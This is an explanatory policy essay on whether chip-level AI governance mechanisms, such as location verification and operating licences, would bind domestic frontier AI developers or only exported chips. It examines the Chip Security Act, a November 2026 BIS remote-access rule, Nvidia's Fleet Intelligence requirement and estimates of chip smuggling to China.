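# Whether hardware-enabled AI governance would bind domestic frontier developers or only exported chips

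## What chip mechanisms do and what it means for one to bind a developer

Hardware-enabled AI governance uses functions in computer chips, in their firmware or in the enclosures around them to check or enforce rules about how people use the chips. These AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units, on which companies train and run large AI models. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies link thousands into a cluster that can work on a single training run or service. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The American debate about chip mechanisms has developed around export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It is an open question whether the mechanisms would ever govern frontier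 developers in their own data centres.

Suppose the same model of Nvidia chip sits in two clusters, one in Texas and one in Malaysia. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to run Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are. A Malaysian provider of that kind will have to install the tool, while a Texan operator can choose whether to. They are treated differently only because Nvidia wrote the requirement for foreign customers. The requirement is company policy, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for ignoring it. The Chip Security Act, a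 US bill to make diversion of exported AI chips detectable, would put the same distinction between domestic and foreign chips into law.

### The families of mechanism

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help to carry out governance policies. Such components are already common outside AI. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and many video games use them to catch cheats. The proposals for AI chips are at very different stages. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 of them and rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The four families that bear most directly on developers are, from least to most intrusive, location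 verification, proof of workload, operating licences and limits on linking chips.

**Location verification** checks roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Satellite positioning would not work because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the signals are too weak inside data centres and too easy to fake.

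Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signed reply arrives after a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × *t*/2 km away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China. A cautious verifier might allow for radio links, whose signals cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, but this would raise the limit only to 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

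Cables bend, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum implied by the delay. This extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes Hainan, so it cannot rule out China even if the chip is nearby.

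The reply in the example does not show that the chip is still in Malaysia, because Singapore is also within 1,000 km of Kuala Lumpur. Even a fast reply does not show who is using the chip or for what. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying chips, and the chips they rent would pass every location check. The method also depends on the key staying in the chip, because a smuggler who extracted it could answer from a computer beside the server. The check also does not disable a chip that fails it.

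Location verification is cheap and close to ready. Nvidia's tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that it would need several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both estimates are very small compared with the price of one large cluster.

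**Proof of workload** produces evidence of what a chip has computed. Much of it relies on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off region of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A chip can sign statements about its own work from inside that region. A developer could in principle use these statements to show a regulator that a training run stayed below a computing threshold, that a particular safety test ran, or that a prohibited dataset was not used, without handing over the model or the data. Another approach is proof of learning, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records the data used between them. An inspector then reruns a few segments of the training to check that each snapshot leads to the next.

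Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Its engineers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, though usable for domestic regulation where computing providers cooperate. The larger difficulty is that, in the literature Ansari reviewed, the protected mode on GPUs did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. Even a verified count of operations does not measure how dangerous the finished model is, and somebody else has to act on it.

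An **operating licence** is a renewable cryptographic permission without which a chip slows down or stops. It can expire after a set time or a set amount of work. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU whose licence has lapsed falls to 1% of its normal performance. This is the first family of mechanisms that can stop a chip. An expired licence halts medical research and weapons design alike, and the issuer needs outside grounds for refusing renewal, such as a failed location check. CNAS stresses that such a licence does not imply a remote shutdown at will. The chip runs until its current permission is used up, so an issuer of 30-day licences might wait most of a month for a refusal to take effect.

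The licence-checking circuitry can be small. In a design by the compute-security researcher James Petrie, which Ansari summarises, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would occupy about half a per cent of an H100. Protecting chips from tampering is harder, and an earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), estimated that it would take 18 months to four years to develop that protection. Ansari expects another four years to pass before enough hardened chips are in use. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, already plans a bill for next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

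**Limits on linking chips** restrict how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group. A chip might keep a list of permitted partners and slow its connection to the rest, or count the devices on its network and throttle itself above a fixed number. One proposal would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Unlike a licence, which leaves an approved owner with full use of the hardware, a linking limit prevents the owner from building the large cluster that a frontier developer buys the chips for. CNAS therefore discusses it as a condition for selling to foreign buyers whom Washington only partly trusts.

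Limiting the bandwidth between chips is a doubtful way to block frontier training. New training methods keep reducing the communication that training needs, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are much larger, so these results do not yet rule out bandwidth limits. But no published analysis identifies a bandwidth that would block frontier training and spare other scientific computing, and Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative. Some designs would combine several families of mechanisms in one device, such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed tamper-proof enclosure with its own auditing processor.

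### Four senses of "bind"

To say that a mechanism binds a developer can mean that it is present in the developer's chips, that it is switched on, that the law requires its use, or that someone other than the operator holds the keys. A mechanism can easily meet some of these conditions without the others, and its presence alone does very little to constrain the developer.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips carry certificates that let them sign measurements of their own state. Nvidia's developer post on Fleet Intelligence describes a software agent that runs on the operator's machines, collects those measurements and sends them to be checked. If a developer in Texas never installs the agent, its chips still have the mechanism, but nobody uses it. CNAS saw this as an advantage in 2024, writing that security features, once mandated in the most powerful chips, "need not be used immediately". A developer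 wary of regulation could see it as a risk, because a later government could start using the features without first spending years on hardware work.

Companies can also switch on a mechanism when no law requires it. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres are free of tampering, for its own security. Lambda, an American cloud company, was an early user of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. When Nvidia first announced the service, it described it as opt-in and customer-installed, and said the software could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU operates.

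A developer's legal duties may not match what its chips can do. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, Nvidia might well build one version of each chip for all its customers, and the Texan developer would then have chips with a location function that no law required it to use. Infobae reports that the bill would accept site inspections or sworn company statements as well as signals from the chip, so the law could cover the Malaysian operator's cluster even if its chips sent no signals.

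Whether a chip mechanism binds a developer depends on who holds its keys and whether those keys only verify the chip or also permit it to run. A chip under Fleet Intelligence signs its evidence with certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service returns a pass or a fail. The operator therefore depends on Nvidia to vouch for the chips, but Nvidia can't use this system to stop them. An operating licence would let its issuer stop them. CNAS expected the issuer to be the manufacturer or a regulator, but it could also be the developer. A company worried about theft might license its own chips from its own server, so that stolen ones soon became useless. Those chips would have a working off-switch, but it would not bind the company because no outside party would control it.

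For the two clusters in the opening example, the position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Sense of "bind" | Texan cluster | Malaysian cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the chip | Yes | Yes |
| Switched on | If the operator chooses | Nvidia requires it of some providers |
| Required by law | The Chip Security Act would not require it | The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diversion |
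| Keys held by someone else | Nvidia can check but not stop the chips | Nvidia can check but not stop the chips |

### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

Export controls apply to movements of goods and to changes in who uses them. An export takes an item out of the United States, as when a supplier ships servers from Texas to Malaysia. A re-export moves it from one foreign country to another. The IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers mostly rely on re-export, with a shell company or distributor importing chips legally into a third country, relabeling them and sending them on to China. In an in-country transfer, an item passes to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, as when one Malaysian company sells its servers to another across town. Location verification could expose the re-export to China but would miss the sale between the Malaysian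 companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put a rule into effect on 19 November 2026 that uses all three terms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, with an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. A separate part of the rule applies worldwide to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Under that part, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their use changes. These licences are government documents, unlike cryptographic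 licences, which would sit in the chip and could stop it from working. A Texan company that buys chips from an American supplier and runs them in Texas has made no export, re-export or in-country transfer.

People disagree about where the mechanisms should apply. Supporters of export-only scope would require them on chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, because they worry about diversion to China. Supporters of domestic scope would also require them in frontier developers' own clusters, because those clusters produce the most capable models. Others oppose any mandate, and Nvidia argued in a statement covered by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into the chip.

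## What current bills and rules cover

In early December 2026, no American statute required a mechanism in any AI chip. The Chip Security Act would be the first to do so, and Congress was close to passing it. The BIS rule of November 2026 was already in force, but it relies on government licences and customer checks and doesn't require a mechanism in the chip. Nvidia's policy on Fleet Intelligence was then the only measure that would make anyone switch a mechanism on. None of the three covers a developer's cluster in Texas. Their treatment of overseas clusters depends on who operates the cluster, which country it is in and where its owner is headquartered.

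### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Export licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip had left its declared location, reached a different user or been tampered with.

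The bill also had a second stage, in which Commerce would study further mechanisms within a year. These included workload verification (the proof-of-workload family) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work, which could include a remote off-switch. Commerce could consider any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary thought appropriate. If the Secretary then judged a mechanism appropriate, the department would have to require it on exported chips within two years of the study. Both stages applied only to chips that left the country or changed hands abroad, and the bill contained no clause on chips inside the United States.

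Bill Huizenga, a congressman from Michigan, offered a longer House version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers the same three kinds of movement, but it changes what has to accompany the chip. Cotton's bill would have had every chip "outfitted" with location verification. Under the House text a chip must be "secured by" a mechanism that can show whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The mechanism need not be in the chip at all, since the definition accepts any of the following:

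- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from certain owners that they can account for all their chips
- location verification through a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Much therefore depends on what Commerce chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text replaced those words with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress. If the department recommended only site inspections, it could meet the requirement without a signal from any chip. Rehman, who reports having no legal training, also objects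 that the inspections need only be periodic. An operator who knows when an inspector is coming can move incriminating hardware first, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at random or on short notice.

The House timetable is slower than Cotton's. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the final rule would be due in late December 2027, while Cotton's 180-day deadline would fall in June 2027. The first requirements could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law.

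The House text leaves better techniques to a second stage. Commerce would assess possible enhancements within two years and then have up to two more years to require them, so the first might not reach exported chips until the end of 2030. The House text also drops two methods from the list to be studied, workload verification and changes to the functions of illicitly acquired chips, though Commerce could still study either under a general phrase about preventing unauthorised use. It permits the Secretary to impose whatever the study finds appropriate, whereas Cotton's bill required it. These changes matter more than the delay for anyone who hopes export law will produce tools for checking training runs, because workload verification is the family of mechanisms that could show what a developer had trained.

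American companies with clusters abroad have an easier way to comply. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, can periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for. The Secretary must first be satisfied that the company has certified its continuous and secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A US developer that runs its own data centre in Europe could therefore comply with signed inventories and never switch on a location function. The same option is open to any other entity the Secretary considers reliable, which might include a foreign developer. However, the conditions about control and repair mention only US-headquartered companies, so it is unclear what a reliable foreign company would have to certify.

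### What the bill leaves open at home

Near its end, the House text has six rules of construction, which limit how the rest of the section can be read. Under the sixth, "nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" apply any of the section's requirements or regulations to covered chips in the United States. Two others use the same wording for requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area), and for mandating a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

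Because the amendment uses the word "direct", it establishes only that Congress has not ordered the Secretary to do these things. It does not prohibit them, so the Secretary could still do them if the power exists elsewhere in law.

The Secretary could arguably require a kill switch on an exported chip, because the second stage allows the Secretary to require enhanced mechanisms on exports. An official who wanted a geofence on chips bound for Malaysia could claim that the section permits one without directing it. Nvidia would presumably answer that Congress mentioned geofences in order to exclude them, and that disabling a chip does not verify where it went. The second objection is a good one, since the House text defines mechanisms mainly by their ability to show that a chip has not been diverted.

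The Secretary could not make that argument about a chip in Texas. Every requirement in the section applies to a chip that someone has exported or is moving abroad, so the Secretary would need a different statute. The fifth rule preserves any enforcement authority that the Secretary or another department has under the Export Control Reform Act or any other law. It would stop a company from arguing that the Chip Security Act had repealed such a power, but it does not create one. The sixth rule therefore confirms a limit that the scope clause already sets, and domestic chips would still be outside the mandate, as they were under Cotton's version, if negotiators removed that rule from the final bill.

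Two other clauses bear on domestic chips, though weakly. Commerce must develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of chip security mechanisms, a phrase not limited to exports. The sixth rule does not obviously restrain these incentives, because they are not requirements. The amendment lists no incentives, but it calls for Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. If that opened more foreign markets to Nvidia, the company would have another reason to build one version of each chip for all its customers, including domestic ones.

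The other clause lets the Secretary keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current user. The neighboring powers, to verify chips and to demand information about them, cover only chips exported or transferred abroad. The record clause does not itself contain that limit. But Commerce could not use the section to make a domestic developer provide this information, so a record of domestic chips would depend on voluntary reporting or other law.

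### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Since then, its route into law has been the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill to which Congress attaches many unrelated measures. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version in a 50–46 vote.

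House and Senate leaders later agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final defence package, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Her anonymous sources called the changes to the bills minimal. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. Inclusion was a significant hurdle, because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got another chip bill removed from the defence package.

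Congress had not yet published the final text, so it was unconfirmed whether the clause on domestic chips had survived. The requirement still seems to cover only exported chips. Eastland describes it as requiring chips "sent abroad" to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. The House text likewise covers exported chips and allows alternatives to a signal from the chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described it similarly before Nvidia's chief executive testified at a hearing that day, saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

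### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets Chinese companies that rent overseas chips, a practice that location checks cannot detect. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. Of the two parts that matter for developers, one controls what data centres do with chips and the other controls which countries chips can go to.

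Under the first part, a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. "Chinese" here means any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of 750.

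That is well below the thousands of chips in a frontier cluster. The count covers the capacity that Chinese customers can use, however large the data centre is, and a provider can't avoid it by splitting capacity between sites that share work as one system. Smaller deals can still fall under an older control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS now reads that control as covering a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS claims that the control always had this meaning and advises companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves.

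The control continues after the sale, so if a data centre later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The control also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

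The supplier has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, and keep the answers. None of this relies on the chip to report anything. Holland & Knight's lawyers conclude that if the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review describes a milder consequence, in which the missing answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, a false customer list would go undetected unless an inspector or whistleblower caught it.

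The first part of the rule probably does not apply to a data centre in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company, because a chip that stays in Texas makes none of the movements that need a licence. BIS's explanation mentions data centres "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas data centers". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as one on operators at data centres outside the United States. If this reading is right, a Chinese company could rent chips in Texas that the rule would stop it from renting in Malaysia.

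Whether the control applies can also depend on what developers operating outside the United States do with their models. According to Holland & Knight, BIS extends the control to a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A US developer that rented a large cluster in Malaysia and sold model access to a firm in Shanghai might therefore create licensing problems for the data centre's owner. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating a frontier developer's business, but it still depends on who benefits from the computing. It sets no conditions on how dangerous a model may be or how the developer tests it.

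The second part is the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other named countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. In the five countries, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies also covers their subsidiaries if the supplier reports the transaction. So a US developer can build its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence for the chips, while a French developer building there needs one.

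The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule would have required licenses for exports worldwide, including to allies, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The control on weights was the part of export law that dealt most directly with what frontier developers make. Without it, the chip rules apply less directly to those developers than they did on paper in early 2025.

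BIS also left out of its November rule a requirement from a March 2026 draft for software to stop exported chips from linking into clusters. BIS's summary of the rule does not include this requirement, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Holland & Knight lists it among the changes.

The legal basis for the remote-access control may also be uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule an apparent expansion of the agency's authority and notes that BIS had lobbied for a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed one. Congress may settle the matter. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills advancing alongside the Chip Security Act, has its own provisions on remote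 access, and Nvidia supports legislation to give the November rule an explicit basis. If a court struck down the remote-access control before Congress acted, the licence requirement for the five countries would probably survive, since it concerns ordinary shipments.

### Nvidia's requirement

Eleven days after the BIS rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News reports that the tool will supply evidence for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery and limit the types and quantities of chips it sells to foreign countries.

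The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia had offered it as an optional service since 2025, so most of those GPUs presumably belonged to customers who chose it, some of them American. The figure does not show how many foreign chips the new requirement will add. The requirement leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use and cannot cover chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs. The Chip Security Act would cover other makers' chips if they met its technical definition, because it applies to classes of product regardless of who designed them.

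A provider that installs Fleet Intelligence now may find it easier to comply with the Act later. The House text accepts location verification through a trusted server as one method, but Commerce would have to decide whether to trust servers run by Nvidia. It might hesitate because Nvidia would be vouching for the location of chips it had sold.

### Four clusters compared

Suppose a US developer owns one cluster in Texas and another in France, and rents a third from a Malaysian neocloud. A French developer owns a cluster near the US developer's cluster in France. All four clusters use new Nvidia chips, and the June text of the Chip Security Act has become law. The table shows which requirements would apply to each cluster.

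| Cluster | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | BIS rule (November 2026) | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer's own, in Texas | Nothing | No licence for chips that stay in the United States | Optional |
| US developer's own, in France | A way to detect diversion; the developer's own attestation can be enough | No licence to ship to France; one needed to supply Chinese companies above the threshold | Probably optional, as the developer is not a cloud provider |
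| Rented by the US developer, in Malaysia | A way to detect diversion, which the provider would probably have to supply | Supplier probably needs a licence to ship to the provider; another licence issue if Chinese companies use capacity above the threshold | Required if the provider is one of those Nvidia selects |
| French developer's own, in France | A way to detect diversion; attestation only if the Secretary finds the developer reliable | Same as the US developer's cluster in France | Probably optional, unless the developer also rents out chips |

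The Malaysian row is the least certain. The BIS exemption covers US-headquartered companies that are the final recipient or end user of the chips, and here the recipient is the Malaysian provider. The American tenant might argue that it is the end user, but BIS has traditionally treated rented computing as a service rather than a transfer of chips, which weakens that argument. Under the Chip Security Act, the tenant also could not easily attest to continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of machines it does not own. A developer that rents abroad therefore depends on the provider's compliance, unlike a developer with its own data centre.

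The House text also requires that the chip be secured but does not fully settle who must secure it. It instructs Commerce to seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement covers. The duty could fall on the designer, the exporter or the operator, but companies that only manufacture chips to another firm's design are exempt. The requirement applies to chips that someone exports or transfers, so it might not cover a cluster that reached France before the rules took effect and never changed hands or use.

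The two clusters in France would hold the same chips under the same French law. The US developer could apply for the attestation route because of where it is headquartered, while the French developer would first have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable. The French developer would be at an even greater disadvantage against an American rival that trains only in Texas, because that rival would have no obligations under the Act. The Act covers exports to every foreign country, including France, which is a close ally and not a destination of concern.

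Commerce could reduce this difference. The House text lets requirements vary by region and by party according to the risk of diversion, so a French developer with a good record might only have to provide a regular signed inventory. The Secretary could also waive requirements that unduly burdened American competitiveness, subject to further conditions, including evidence that existing export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. None of these adjustments would make either developer disclose what it trains, because the Act's duties concern whether the chips have gone to a forbidden country. A developer that could account for every chip in France would meet those duties whatever model it was building there.

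## The case for covering only exported chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to keep American chips away from China's armed forces and AI companies. For that purpose they only need to know where the chips are, so they don't see it as a fault that the bill ignores what a developer trains. Even some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI itself support this narrow aim. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that works on those risks, and its advocacy arm, CAIS Action Fund, presents the bill's scope as a merit. The fund's *The Chip Security Act* reassures critics that the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute".

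### Why supporters stop at the border

The argument starts from the danger of an adversary having computing power. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Representative Bill Foster predicted that Americans would one day discover the Chinese military designing weapons with large arrays of chips, or working on artificial general intelligence, which he called "as immediate as nuclear technology". *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the nation able to deploy the most advanced processors can train the most sophisticated models.

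CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. These figures come from a dataset of supercomputers rather than a full count. CNAS (2026) adds that every chip exported to a competing country such as China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. On this reasoning, a frontier developer's cluster in Texas is part of the lead that export controls protect, and a mechanism that slowed the cluster would help the adversary.

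A tracking rule can reduce China's computing power only if much of that power comes from diverted chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that Chinese factories cannot replace those chips, since Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was 1.8 million. But Chinese companies have other ways to use American chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting through the cloud supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Some purchases are also legal. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes that the Trump administration approved exports of certain advanced chips to mainland China in December 2025. Location checks would not stop cloud renting or legal purchases. Supporters can reply that the November BIS rule addresses overseas renting, and that Washington can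 refuse legal sales but has no chance to refuse sales it doesn't know about.

Supporters say less about why domestic chips need no mechanism, but presumably they think existing legal powers are enough. Federal agents can get a warrant to search a data centre in Texas, and a court can order its owner to hand over records. Overseas, BIS needs help from the host government and often does not know where to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the agency "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that most AI chips sold abroad come from factories outside the United States, so American law enforcement has fewer chances to notice a diversion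 or step in.

A rule covering only exported chips is also easier to pass. In May 2025 Foster wanted to require chips to report their location and to be unable to start up without a valid export licence. Congress took up location tracking in the Chip Security Act, and Foster plans to put the start-up lock in a bill next year. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that industry resistance stalled or weakened earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches. A mandate on domestic clusters would probably add frontier developers and cloud companies to the opposition.

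The bill does not require kill switches, but CAIS Action Fund goes too far when it tries to reassure the industry by claiming that the bill forbids them. Its argument that the bill would place little burden on the government is stronger, because companies would collect the location data themselves and alert officials only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

### The evidence on smuggling

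In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the effort new urgency.

A broker pleaded guilty in New York in a case about the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Dorsey uses the same figure for the proceeds of smuggled chip sales, but the broker's plea does not prove that servers worth that much reached China.

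The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, had produced no public finding of guilt by mid-November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean authorities that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, facilitated at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, a figure that remains unconfirmed. Megaspeed said its business is legitimate and lawful in a statement quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology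 amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Supporters could argue that a location check would have quickly shown whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia, whereas investigators did not carry out their inspection until the year after they opened the case. But a location check would not have shown whether Chinese companies were renting chips there.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move in total. Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which set only a minimum. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% stays hidden, it is ten times as much. The published estimates therefore vary widely:

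- 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, an estimate that CAIS Action Fund cites
- more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 together, which Tavenner equates to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026
- 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a range that A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) attributes to the research institute Epoch AI.

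Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Epoch measures computing power in units of one H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries classifying the same goods differently.

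In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) looked for individual transactions. According to Tom's Hardware, the report traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than the billions in the estimates. Kondi also examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer under US scrutiny, but the size of a company's imports does not show where the chips ended up.

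Nvidia has argued that chip diversion is negligible. A spokesperson said in October 2026 that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA. That figure excludes any diversion that has not reached court. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By 3 December 2026 he had acknowledged that some chips had gone to China, according to headlines on CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but its size is uncertain by at least several-fold.

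### What a location check would add

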